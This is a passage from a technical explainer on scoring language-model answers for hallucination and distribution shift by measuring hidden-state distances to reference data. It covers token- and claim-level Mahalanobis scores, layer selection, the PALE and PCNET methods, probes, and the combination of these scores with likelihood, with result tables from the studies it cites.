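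This is good evidence for ATMD as a complete method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scoring tokens separately. ATMD also selects correct answers, and both ATMD and ATRMD did consistently worse without that selection. Token-level scores also have many more vectors for estimating the covariance. Most datasets had 2,000 training prompts, so if the averaged-vector scores used the same prompts, they had at most 2,000 vectors for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better covariance estimate.

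### Why middle layers might work better

Bhatnagar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a separate classifier on each layer's hidden states and tested the classifiers on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions about named people, places and things. The AUROC peaked at 0.877 at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The peak was around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma 3 4B. In all three models, the last layer had a lower AUROC than the best middle layer.

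Their explanation is that the final layers prepare the choice of the next token, which doesn't require information about how reliable the answer is, so the model may discard that information. The layer curves fit this conjecture, but they would look the same if the information were still in the last layer and just harder for a small classifier to extract.

Wang, Cao and colleagues offer a related conjecture based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions that a set of vectors fills. They estimate it from each vector's distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of $D$ dimensions, the logarithm of $r_2/r_1$ averages $1/D$, so an average of 0.1 indicates about ten dimensions. The estimated dimension typically peaks in the middle layers and often again near the end. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second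 reflects details of wording that the model needs to predict the next token.

On this basis they select the layer at the first peak in intrinsic dimension, skipping any peak after which the dimension rises again within a few layers. The rule requires no labels and picked the best layer or one close to it across their models and datasets. They also tried simpler criteria, such as the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension or the one where a classifier trained most easily, but none worked reliably.

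A developer could use the same rule to choose a layer for ATMD, but the evidence for it comes from classifiers trained on labelled answers. A classifier can use any direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas MD gives more weight to directions in which the reference data vary less. The best layer for MD may therefore differ.

There is no agreed layer depth. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) places its classifier at 95% of the model's depth by default, which would be layer 30 in a 32-layer model. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) argues that the useful signals appear in different layers and tokens from one response to the next, so any fixed selection misses some of them. Its classifier uses features from all the layers and answer tokens.

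Published layer results also tend to overstate performance. In their main comparison, Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each method, model and dataset. The highest of 32 noisy layer results is partly luck, so a developer should choose the layer on one set of graded answers and measure its performance on another.

### Using all the layers: SATMD and SATRMD

Instead of choosing one layer, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues let a regression combine them all. The supervised versions of their scores, SATMD and SATRMD, require graded answers and six steps:

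1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to fit a mean and covariance for every layer. For SATRMD, fit the background densities as well.
3. For each answer in the second part, compute ATMD or ATRMD at every layer. With Llama 3.1 8B this gives 32 numbers per answer.
4. Reduce these numbers to 10 with PCA.
5. Train a linear regression to predict the answer's quality, with the sign reversed so that a high output means a bad answer.
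6. Refit the densities on all the training data, and keep the regression.

The split matters because answers used to fit a density lie closer to it than new answers do. Without the split, the regression would learn from smaller distances than those of new answers. PCA is used because neighbouring layers give nearly the same distances, and a regression on highly correlated inputs tends to overfit. In tests of two methods that also use likelihood, 10 or 20 components worked best on most datasets, but results barely changed above five.

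Step 6 changes the scale of the distances when answers are short. By the earlier formula for the inverse covariance, a density fitted to 10,000 independent tokens with 4,096 dimensions makes new distances 69% too large. With 20,000 tokens, the excess is 26%. Refitting on 20,000 tokens instead of 10,000 would therefore shrink every MD by about a quarter after the regression has learned its weights. For SATMD alone, an equal change in all layers leaves the ranking unchanged. If the regression also includes likelihood, the change alters the balance between the two. It also changes RMD if the background density stays the same.

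The regression also changes what the score means. ATMD treats a larger distance as worse, but SATMD can learn the opposite for layers where wrong answers lie closer to the reference mean. A good result for SATMD therefore shows that the distances contain information about quality, which does not necessarily mean that wrong answers are unusual.

These are the PRRs without any help from likelihood. Accuracy is the quality measure for GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore for the rest:

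| Dataset | Llama 3.1, SATMD | Llama 3.1, SATRMD | Gemma 2, SATMD | Gemma 2, SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.062 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.239 |
| SamSum | 0.232 | 0.282 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.030 | −0.004 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| PubMedQA | 0.183 | 0.213 | 0.076 | 0.299 |
| MedQUAD | 0.552 | 0.559 | −0.027 | 0.479 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.230 | 0.251 | 0.294 | 0.293 |
| CoQA | 0.310 | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
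| SciQ | 0.385 | 0.542 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| TriviaQA | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.571 | 0.450 |
| GSM8k | 0.587 | 0.606 | 0.682 | 0.550 |
| MMLU | 0.623 | 0.504 | 0.657 | 0.537 |
| Mean | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.331 | 0.373 |

The scores were most useful for mathematics and multiple-choice questions and nearly useless for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. SATRMD did better than SATMD on average, mainly because it avoided failures such as SATMD's on MedQUAD with Gemma 2. On most datasets, the regression did about as well as the best single layer or better, so developers don't have to find that layer.

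Scoring every layer uses more memory than scoring one. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions takes about 67 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers, so 32 layers need 2.1 gigabytes, and SATRMD needs twice that.

### Scoring one claim at a time

A long answer may contain twenty statements, one of which is false. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show the reader which statement to check. Claim-level scoring gives each statement its own score.

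A claim is a single checkable assertion, which may be only part of a sentence. In an example from *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026), a sentence stating that the Transformer architecture appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022 makes two claims. A sentence stating that transformers are more elegant than older networks makes none, because it expresses a preference.

The system first has to split the answer into claims, usually with another language model, and then match each claim to the tokens that express it. These tokens are not always next to each other. In "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes", the claim about the prizes consists of "Marie Curie" and "won two Nobel Prizes", and the name is also part of the claim about her birthplace.

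Given the set of tokens $C$ for a claim, the simplest density score averages over those tokens only:

$$\mathrm{ATMD}_l(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C}\mathrm{MD}_l(h_{l,t})$$

In the earlier calculation, this raised the wrong date's score from 1.6 to 3.5 standard deviations. The states still depend on the rest of the answer through attention, so the scores of neighbouring claims are not independent.

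Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested claim-level scores on long answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, with false claims as the positive class:

| Score | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's tokens | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 0.638 | 0.276 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.716 | 0.388 |
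| Regression on SATRMD and claim-conditioned probability | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| Hybrid of SATRMD and claim-conditioned probability | 0.750 | 0.410 |

Claim-conditioned probability is a likelihood score designed to exclude uncertainty about wording, so that uncertainty over whether to write "film" or "movie" doesn't count against a claim. The second measure, which is higher when a detector finds false claims without flagging many true ones, gives broadly similar results.

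On its own, SATRMD was barely better than plain token probabilities, but adding it to claim-conditioned probability raised the AUROC by 0.034 over claim-conditioned probability alone. This result comes from only one model, so it is unclear how far it would carry over to others.

### Scores that follow changes across layers or tokens

The methods described so far measure where hidden states lie. Other methods measure how the states change as the model processes a text, and only some of these are density scores.

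Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed a density score of this kind for mathematics, where final answers look so alike that their output vectors reveal little. They fit a Gaussian to the averaged output vectors at each layer, compute the MD of a new answer at every layer, and average the changes between neighbouring layers. With $f_l$ for the MD at layer $l$, their trajectory volatility score is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}|f_l - f_{l-1}|$$

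Suppose one answer has MDs of 100, 110, 105 and 108 at four successive layers, and another has 100, 160, 90 and 108. Both end at 108, so a last-layer score cannot separate them, but their volatilities are 6 and about 49.

The idea came from a pattern in Llama 2 7B. The averaged vector changed little until about layer 20, for both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Then the changes grew, but they soon shrank again for familiar arithmetic and stayed large for other problems. The proposed explanation, again a conjecture, is that the model has mostly computed a familiar answer by that point.

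The score detected shifts very well. Besides the Llama 2 results given earlier, it had AUROCs of 0.949 for near shifts and 0.935 for far shifts on GPT-2 XL. On Llama 2, a threshold that caught 95% of near-shift problems falsely flagged 28% of familiar ones, compared with 85% for the best alternative. A smoothed version was unreliable, improving far-shift detection on GPT-2 XL but having an AUROC of only 0.570 for near shifts on Llama 2.

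The score was much less closely related to whether the answer was correct. Kendall's τ between the two was about 0.16 on Llama 2, although this was twice the best value among the alternatives. The test also mixed familiar and unfamiliar problems, so if the model fails more often on the unfamiliar ones, a score that detects only distribution shift would also show some correlation with correctness.

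Chain-of-Embedding also follows the path through the layers, but without reference data. It combines the length and angle of the steps between successive layers and assumes that right and wrong answers differ in a fixed way. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, found that this difference varies between models. On science questions from SciQ, one version of the score had an AUROC of 0.654 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.323 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. They also showed that answers with clearly different paths can have identical scores, because the score retains only average step sizes. The trajectory volatility score also averages step sizes, so in principle it has the same weakness.

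Srey and colleagues instead measure how widely a single token's hidden states spread across the layers. For each token they compute the following:

- The logarithm of the determinant of the covariance of its layer vectors, which measures their overall spread.
- The circular variance, which measures their spread in direction. It is 1 minus the length of the average after scaling every vector to length 1. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way, and 0.29 for two vectors at right angles.
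- The entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token.

A small transformer, trained on labelled answers, then processes these numbers in order, together with compressed hidden states. Keeping the order preserves local signals. For example, in the false statement "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the spread rises sharply at "Portugal", which an average over the sentence would hide.

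The method computes a covariance but is not a density score, because the covariance describes one token's path and not a set of reference texts. When the training and test data came from different datasets, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.122 with the three numbers above and 0.217 with raw hidden states. After that drop, the average AUROC with the three numbers was only 0.606.

*DRIFT* trains a classifier on the hidden states of one middle layer. It does not measure change between layers, so it falls outside this group, even though its full title refers to "representational inconsistencies". On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that call for reasoning, its AUROC rose steadily by 0.049 as the share of answer tokens available to the classifier grew from 5% to 100%, so the useful information was spread over the answer.

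The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues compares the tokens of one text within a single layer. It puts their hidden states in a matrix and computes the singular values, which measure how much the states extend in each of their main directions. The score is the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. If the values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and the cut-off is a third of the largest, the score is 3. They expect an unsupported claim to add directions, because the model represents both the claim and some conflicting information, but they warn that long or complex texts can also raise the score. With the best layer for each model, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on one collection of annotated answers and 0.57 to 0.62 on summaries.

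| Method | What it measures | Density score? |
|---|---|---|
| ATMD, ATRMD | Each token's distance from reference tokens, at one layer | Yes |
| SATMD, SATRMD | The same distances at all layers, combined by regression | Yes, with supervision |
| Trajectory volatility | Changes in MD between layers | Yes |
| Chain-of-Embedding | Length and angle of steps between layers | No |
| Internal dispersion (Srey and colleagues) | Spread of each token's states across layers | No |
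| *DRIFT* | Labelled patterns in one middle layer | No |
| D-Score | Number of large directions across a text's tokens | No |

The prompt-based distance of Oblovatny and colleagues falls in between, since it compares two sets of vectors without fitting a density to reference data. Their results suggest that a whole layer may be too coarse a unit to score. On SQuAD, using selected attention heads instead of selected layers raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.78 with Llama 2 7B and from 0.83 to 0.93 with Mistral 7B. The difference was small on summaries.

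### Extreme values, punctuation and position

A few numbers in a model's hidden states can be far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 2,622 in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. They occurred in only two of the 4,096 dimensions and on two tokens: the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. The values hardly depended on the content. Replacing them with their averages left the model's performance unchanged, while setting them to zero ruined it.

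*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as present in every model examined so far. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their size stays fixed within specific dimensions, whatever the input, in Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models. The affected tokens vary by model. Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 have them only on the first token, but in Mistral 7B, Sun and colleagues also found them on punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

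In Llama 2 7B, these values appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, a range that includes the middle layers, where token-level scores usually work best. The formulas show how these values could distort density scores, but the size of the effect in practice is not known.

When vectors are averaged over the input tokens, a large value in the first token can make a dimension measure little except prompt length. If the first token has a value of 2,622 in some dimension and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is about 131 for a 20-token prompt and 13 for a 200-token prompt.

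A second problem arises when the extreme value moves from the prompt to the answer. Suppose that all the reference prompts contain a full stop, so the extreme value always falls in the prompt. The dimension then has a standard deviation of, say, 0.5 across the answer tokens. If a user sends a prompt with no full stop or line break, the first full stop falls in the answer, and a value of 2,500 there adds 25 million to that token's MD. Averaged over a 50-token answer, this adds 500,000 to an ATMD that is ordinarily around 4,096.

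Changing the formatting can also move these values to a different token. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral 7B they appear at the first full stop when the text lacks its usual special start marker, and at the marker when it is present. This is another reason to use the same template for reference data and live data.

The extreme values can also distort other scores. The D-Score compares all singular values with the largest, and a single token with a value in the thousands could determine the largest one. Raimondi and colleagues tested the D-Score on three models, including Llama 2 7B.

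A simple precaution is to leave the opening marker and the first delimiter out of both the reference data and the scored text, or else to remove the affected dimensions. These dimensions are easy to find with a threshold. Sun and colleagues count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

Some dimensions have large values at every position. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found these in GPT-2 and other models and concluded that their cause is different from that of models' tendency to attend mostly to the first token. These dimensions are less of a problem for MD than for nearest-neighbour or kernel scores computed without rescaling.

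Punctuation affects the score even without extreme values, because ATMD gives a comma the same weight as a date. In a list of short items, a third of the tokens may be commas and line breaks, which provide little evidence of whether the items are correct.

Position can have a similar effect. Later tokens in an answer follow more of the model's own text, so their hidden states may differ systematically from those of earlier tokens. If they do, a density fitted to all positions together gives some positions higher distances than others, and scores for answers of different lengths are no longer comparable. A developer can check for this by computing the average MD for each position and each kind of token on held-out answers known to be right. If these averages differ much, subtracting the relevant one from each token's distance before averaging over the answer removes the systematic difference.

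## Fitting densities to correct and incorrect answers

A density fitted only to correct answers can miss a wrong answer that looks typical. A developer with graded answers can also fit a second density to the wrong ones. The score then measures whether a new answer is closer to the wrong answers than to the right ones.

### The difference of two distances

Let $\mathrm{MD}_r$ be the distance to the right answers, with mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and $\mathrm{MD}_w$ the distance to the wrong answers, with mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$. The score is

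$$D(z) = \mathrm{MD}_r(z) - \mathrm{MD}_w(z)$$

A high value means the answer resembles the wrong answers more than the correct ones. The score is RMD with the wrong answers in place of the background corpus, so it is again twice a log-likelihood ratio plus a constant.

If both densities are accurate, their likelihood ratio has the highest possible AUROC of any score computed from the same hidden state. Converting the ratio into a probability that the answer is wrong also requires the overall error rate, but this only adds a constant to the log-odds and doesn't affect the ranking.

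### When the detector is a linear classifier

Suppose both groups have the same covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying out the two distances gives a term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ in each, and these cancel:

$$D(z) = 2(\mu_w-\mu_r)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_r - \mu_w^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_w$$

The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$ plus a constant, so the detector is a linear classifier, known as linear discriminant analysis. For example, if right answers have mean (0, 0), wrong answers have mean (1, 1), and both groups have variances of 1 and 0.1, the score is $2z_1 + 20z_2 - 11$. The second number has ten times the weight of the first because its variance within each group is a tenth as large. An answer at the mean of the right answers scores −11, and one at the mean of the wrong answers scores 11.

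Ren and colleagues derived the same result for RMD, treating the task data and the background as two classes of equal size. If the two classes have equal covariances, RMD has the same form as logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The weights can differ because logistic regression fits them to predict the labels, while RMD computes them from means and covariances.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, 2023) uses the same classifier to study how models represent truth. It takes the direction from the mean hidden state of false statements to that of true ones. With a correction for the covariance, this method is linear discriminant analysis. It classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression.

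If the covariances differ, the squared terms no longer cancel, so the score is quadratic and can use differences in spread as well as position. Suppose the hidden states are single numbers, both groups have mean 0, and the variance is 1 for correct answers and 4 for incorrect ones. A linear classifier would have an AUROC of 0.50, but $D = 0.75z^2$, which is high at both extremes, has an AUROC of 0.70.

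Wrong answers might well be more spread out than correct ones, since there are many ways to be wrong. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that genuine answers to a given prompt are more alike in meaning than hallucinated ones. This hypothesis concerns repeated answers to one prompt, but when the answers come from thousands of different questions, differences between topics may account for most of the spread in both correct and wrong answers.

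### Classifier and density compared on distribution shift

Ren and colleagues also compared logistic regression with RMD, using the task data and the web background as the classes. Besides its large advantage on CNN and Daily Mail articles, logistic regression outperformed RMD on articles from 38 news publications, with AUROCs of 0.959 against 0.930 on the input and 0.982 against 0.962 on the output. In translation, it did better on the input for six of nine test sets, with an average AUROC of 0.864 against RMD's 0.843.

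RMD was better than the classifier at showing how large a shift was. Its scores for other news publishers mostly fell between those for BBC articles and those for Reddit stories and chats, whereas the classifier's scores for near and far shifts largely overlapped.

This is likely because a linear classifier measures position along only one direction, the one that best separates BBC articles from web pages. A chat may differ from a BBC article in many other ways that don't affect the classifier's score. RMD uses separate covariances, so its score can reflect these differences.

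### PALE: training answers written on request

Graded wrong answers are expensive to collect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, present PALE, a method that gets a language model to write both groups of answers:

1. Ask a model to answer each training question helpfully and in detail. These answers form the truthful group.
2. Give a model the question and its right answer, and ask for a hallucinated answer instead.
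3. Use another prompt to choose the better of two candidate answers, and keep the best examples.
4. Run the model under test over each question and answer, and save a hidden state.
5. Fit a Gaussian to each group and score new answers by the difference of the two distances.

In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude wrote the training answers. The method avoids human grading, but step 2 still needs a dataset with known right answers. The prompt in step 1 does not include the right answer, so the truthful group may contain some of Claude's mistakes.

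The paper defines the hidden state as an average over tokens, but the experiments use the last token. Li and colleagues estimate each group's covariance by subtracting the group's mean and applying singular value decomposition, keeping only the five directions of greatest variation. As with PCA, the score then does not capture any difference between right and wrong answers that lies outside both groups' top five directions.

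The PALE paper is inconsistent about the sign of its score, so anyone implementing the method should check it. The formula subtracts the distance to the truthful group from the distance to the hallucinated group, which gives truthful answers high scores. In the text and worked examples, however, high scores indicate hallucination. In one example, a correct answer scores −0.21 and two wrong answers score 0.56 and 0.74.

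The tests used four question-answering datasets, with a quarter of each held out. An answer counted as truthful if its BLEURT similarity to the reference answer was above 0.5. The 11 competing methods included perplexity, semantic entropy and HaloScope, which learns to detect hallucinations from a model's unlabelled answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Best of the 11 | PALE |
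|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLaMA 7B* | | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 0.576 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.802 |
| CoQA | 0.698 | 0.632 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| TyDi QA | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.785 | 0.853 |
| *OPT 6.7B* | | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 0.592 | 0.521 | 0.678 | 0.742 |
| TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.743 |
| CoQA | 0.704 | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.786 |
| TyDi QA | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.750 | 0.815 |
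| *Qwen 2.5 7B* | | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 0.652 | 0.588 | 0.737 | 0.837 |
| TriviaQA | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.720 | 0.783 |
| CoQA | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.790 |
| TyDi QA | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.675 | 0.728 |

PALE was the best method in 10 of the 12 cases. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA, asking the model whether its answer was true worked better. On CoQA with LLaMA, PALE was close to chance and did worse than six other methods, including perplexity. The TruthfulQA results are imprecise because the test set has only about 204 questions. If half the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.035, which is larger than PALE's 0.030 lead over HaloScope with LLaMA.

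The results also depend on how the answers are graded. When GPT-4o rather than BLEURT graded them, PALE's AUROC on TyDi QA with LLaMA fell from 0.853 to 0.805, while perplexity's fell from 0.785 to 0.531.

In one experiment on TruthfulQA, fitting densities to both truthful and hallucinated answers improved the AUROC by 11.7% on average over using truthful answers alone, and by 39.0% over using hallucinated answers alone. So most of the useful information came from the truthful answers, but the hallucinated answers added to it.

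A possible weakness is that a model asked to invent a falsehood may not make the same errors as a model trying to answer correctly. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found that hidden-state classifiers trained on errors people had edited into texts did poorly on errors that models made themselves. PALE's results are some evidence against this worry, because it was tested on the models' own answers.

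PALE also transferred fairly well between datasets. With LLaMA, the AUROC averaged 0.742 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.686 when they came from different ones. All four datasets consist of questions with reference answers, so these results are little evidence of how well PALE would transfer to summaries or open-ended chat.

### A density trained to separate the groups

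PALE fits each Gaussian to the hidden states as they are. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti et al., 2026) instead trains a new representation in which wrong answers have low density. Its detector, PCNET, uses a small two-layer network to reduce the last token's final-layer hidden state to 128 numbers. A probabilistic circuit then computes a density for these numbers.

A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated density out of simple ones. At the bottom, each of the 128 numbers has its own one-dimensional density, here a mixture of a Gaussian and two distributions with heavier tails. Product nodes multiply the densities of different numbers, which treats those numbers as independent. Sum nodes take weighted averages of densities, as a Gaussian mixture does. The circuit can represent several clusters and scores an answer in a single pass.

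PCNET trains the network and the circuit together on 250 right and 250 wrong answers. With $z^+$ for a right answer's reduced vector and $z^-$ for a wrong one's, it minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[-\log p(z^+)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ \gamma+\log p(z^-)-\log p(z^+))]$$

with $\alpha$ = 0.8 and $\gamma$ = 5. The density term rewards a high density for right answers. The margin term penalizes any wrong answer whose log-density is not at least 5 below that of a right answer, which means a density about 148 times lower. For example, if the log-densities are −10 for the right answer and −12 for the wrong one, the penalty before weighting is 3.

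PCNET's margin term pushes wrong answers into low-density regions during training, so training partly causes their low density. That low density shows that the hidden states contain information that separates correct from wrong answers, which a classifier could also use. Nielsen and colleagues describe hallucinations as geometric anomalies that fall outside the region of factual states, but their result doesn't show that wrong answers are unusual in the model's original hidden states. Testing that would require fitting the density without any wrong answers. Nielsen and colleagues varied the number of training examples and the size of the reduced vector, but did not test PCNET without the margin term.

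The density term alone cannot define what is unusual, because the network can change the space in which density is measured. It could increase the density of right answers by mapping every hidden state to nearly the same point. Only the margin term trains the network to separate wrong answers from right ones.

These are the AUROCs, averaged over four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Token probabilities | HaloScope | PCNET |
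|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The results on the first three datasets are nearly perfect, but the wrong answers may have been unusually easy to detect. The paper's TriviaQA examples pair a question about Henry VIII's second wife with the wrong answer "PARIS", and a question about what thalassophobia is a fear of with "Jonathan Swift". These look like answers to other questions. A model's own mistake would more likely be another of Henry's wives or another fear.

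Another result suggests that the models did not write the answers. On each dataset, a competing method that judges only the text had almost the same AUROC for all four models, which would be unlikely if each model had written its own answers.

TruthfulQA is the more realistic test because its wrong answers are common misconceptions. PCNET's AUROC on it ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the model. PCNET still outperformed the other methods tested, but its detection was far from perfect.

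### Classifiers that fit no density

With labelled right and wrong answers, one can also train a classifier, usually called a probe, directly on the hidden states. An early example is SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Kang and colleagues describe it as a small neural network trained on the states of one layer, based on the observation that hidden layers carry signals about whether a statement is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses this network alongside simpler classifiers, including logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

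More recent probes work on individual tokens in long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) targets invented names, dates and citations. It uses web search to check the entities in model answers, labels the tokens of fabricated ones, and trains classifiers on those labels. The classifiers, some as simple as a linear probe, can flag a token as soon as the model writes it.

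According to the research programme MATS, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Asking the models to identify their own hallucinations in long answers gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68. Nielsen and colleagues tested PCNET only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and PALE was tested on models of up to 14 billion, so probes have been tested on larger models than either method.

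### What a density adds and what it costs

The main advantage of fitting two densities is that they give two distances, which can reveal answers unlike anything in the training data. Suppose right answers have mean (0, 0), wrong ones have mean (2, 0), and all variances are 1:

| New answer | Distance to right answers | Distance to wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
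| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 10) | 100 | 104 | −4 |

The third answer is far from both groups, but the difference between its two distances is the same as for a typical right answer. A linear probe would also rate the two answers as equally safe. A system that keeps both distances can report that the answer is unfamiliar and the comparison unreliable. PALE's final score keeps only the difference, so it loses this information.

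A density has few parameters only if the developer simplifies the covariance. With 4,096 dimensions, logistic regression has 4,097 parameters. PALE's two sets of five directions, with their means and variances, require about 49,000 numbers, while two full Gaussians require about 16.8 million. Both the simplified and full Gaussians can be fitted by direct calculation, with no training run to tune.

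The main drawback is the assumption that each group is Gaussian. Wrong answers may include invented names, misread questions and arithmetic slips, which could form separate clusters that a single Gaussian describes badly. Logistic regression assumes only that a linear boundary separates the groups reasonably well. But when the Gaussian assumption holds, linear discriminant analysis uses the data more efficiently, which helps when labels are scarce.

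Separate covariances cause another problem when the model is usually right, because there are few wrong answers to fit. Suppose a developer reduces the vectors to 100 dimensions and has 2,000 right answers and 500 wrong ones. The earlier formula for the inverse covariance implies that distances to the right answers are about 5% too large on average, and distances to the wrong answers about 25% too large. An answer equally far from both groups therefore looks closer to the right ones. This error grows with distance, so very unusual answers look safest. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or sharing one covariance, removes this imbalance.

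Neither densities nor classifiers have been consistently better. Li and colleagues found that, on all four datasets, the difference of distances detected hallucinations better than a classifier trained on the same answers. But in Ren and colleagues' distribution-shift experiments, logistic regression usually did better than RMD. Logistic regression needs only the labels that the two densities already require, so it is an easy baseline to include.

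## Combining a density score with sequence likelihood

A system that saves hidden states has already computed its token probabilities, so adding sequence likelihood to a density score takes almost no extra computation. Likelihood reflects how much probability the model gave each token it generated, while density reflects how closely the text resembles the reference data. The English-German system that copied French sentences gave its output high probability, so only the density score revealed the problem. If a summarizer gives similar probabilities to two names in an ordinary BBC article, likelihood is probably the more helpful score.

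### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often describe this difference as one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more training data would not remove it. For example, the English "you" can be "tu" or "vous" in French, and a single sentence may not show which is right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data would reduce it. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) treats the total uncertainty of a prediction as the sum of the two. Following earlier work on classifiers, Ren and colleagues interpret perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the density score as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

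*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) illustrates the idea with a toy experiment in which a small classifier learned to separate ten clusters of points arranged in a circle. The entropy of its predictions was highest where the classes were hard to tell apart, and MD was highest where there were few training points. A combined score flagged both areas. MD was only a "proxy" for epistemic uncertainty, used because a single model offers no direct way to measure it.

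With text, low likelihood is a less reliable sign of ambiguity. The earlier question about the year a minor politician took office has only one right answer, but a model that never learned it may spread its probability over several years. Likelihood is then low because of epistemic uncertainty, which the density score may miss.

The density score also mixes different kinds of uncertainty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that MD was designed to detect out-of-distribution samples but also reflects aleatoric uncertainty. An input halfway between two classes can be far from both class means just because it is ambiguous. For classifiers, the text suggests comparing the distances to the two nearest classes, since a ratio near one indicates ambiguity, but a text generator has no classes to compare. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge, as with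 the chess question sent to the insurance assistant.

### Predicting the quality of summaries

The main test of the combination is a study of selective generation, in which a system uses a score to decide whether an output is good enough to show. Ren and colleagues used the same summarizer as in their shift-detection work and took 100 articles or dialogues from each of four datasets. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness to the source and fluency, and the study used the median. The median ratings, divided by 5, averaged 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for SamSum dialogues.

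The table shows Kendall's τ between the human ratings and each score with its sign reversed. The NLI score comes from a separate model that predicts whether the summary follows from the article. The rank sum and the regression combine perplexity with density scores, as explained below.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | SamSum | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
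| NLI score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and input RMD | 0.186 | 0.134 | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.358 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity was most useful on familiar articles and nearly useless on dialogues. Output RMD showed the opposite pattern, which is the best evidence that the two complement each other. Each dataset had only 100 summaries, and at that size τ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The values for RMD on BBC articles are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and many of the smaller differences are uncertain.

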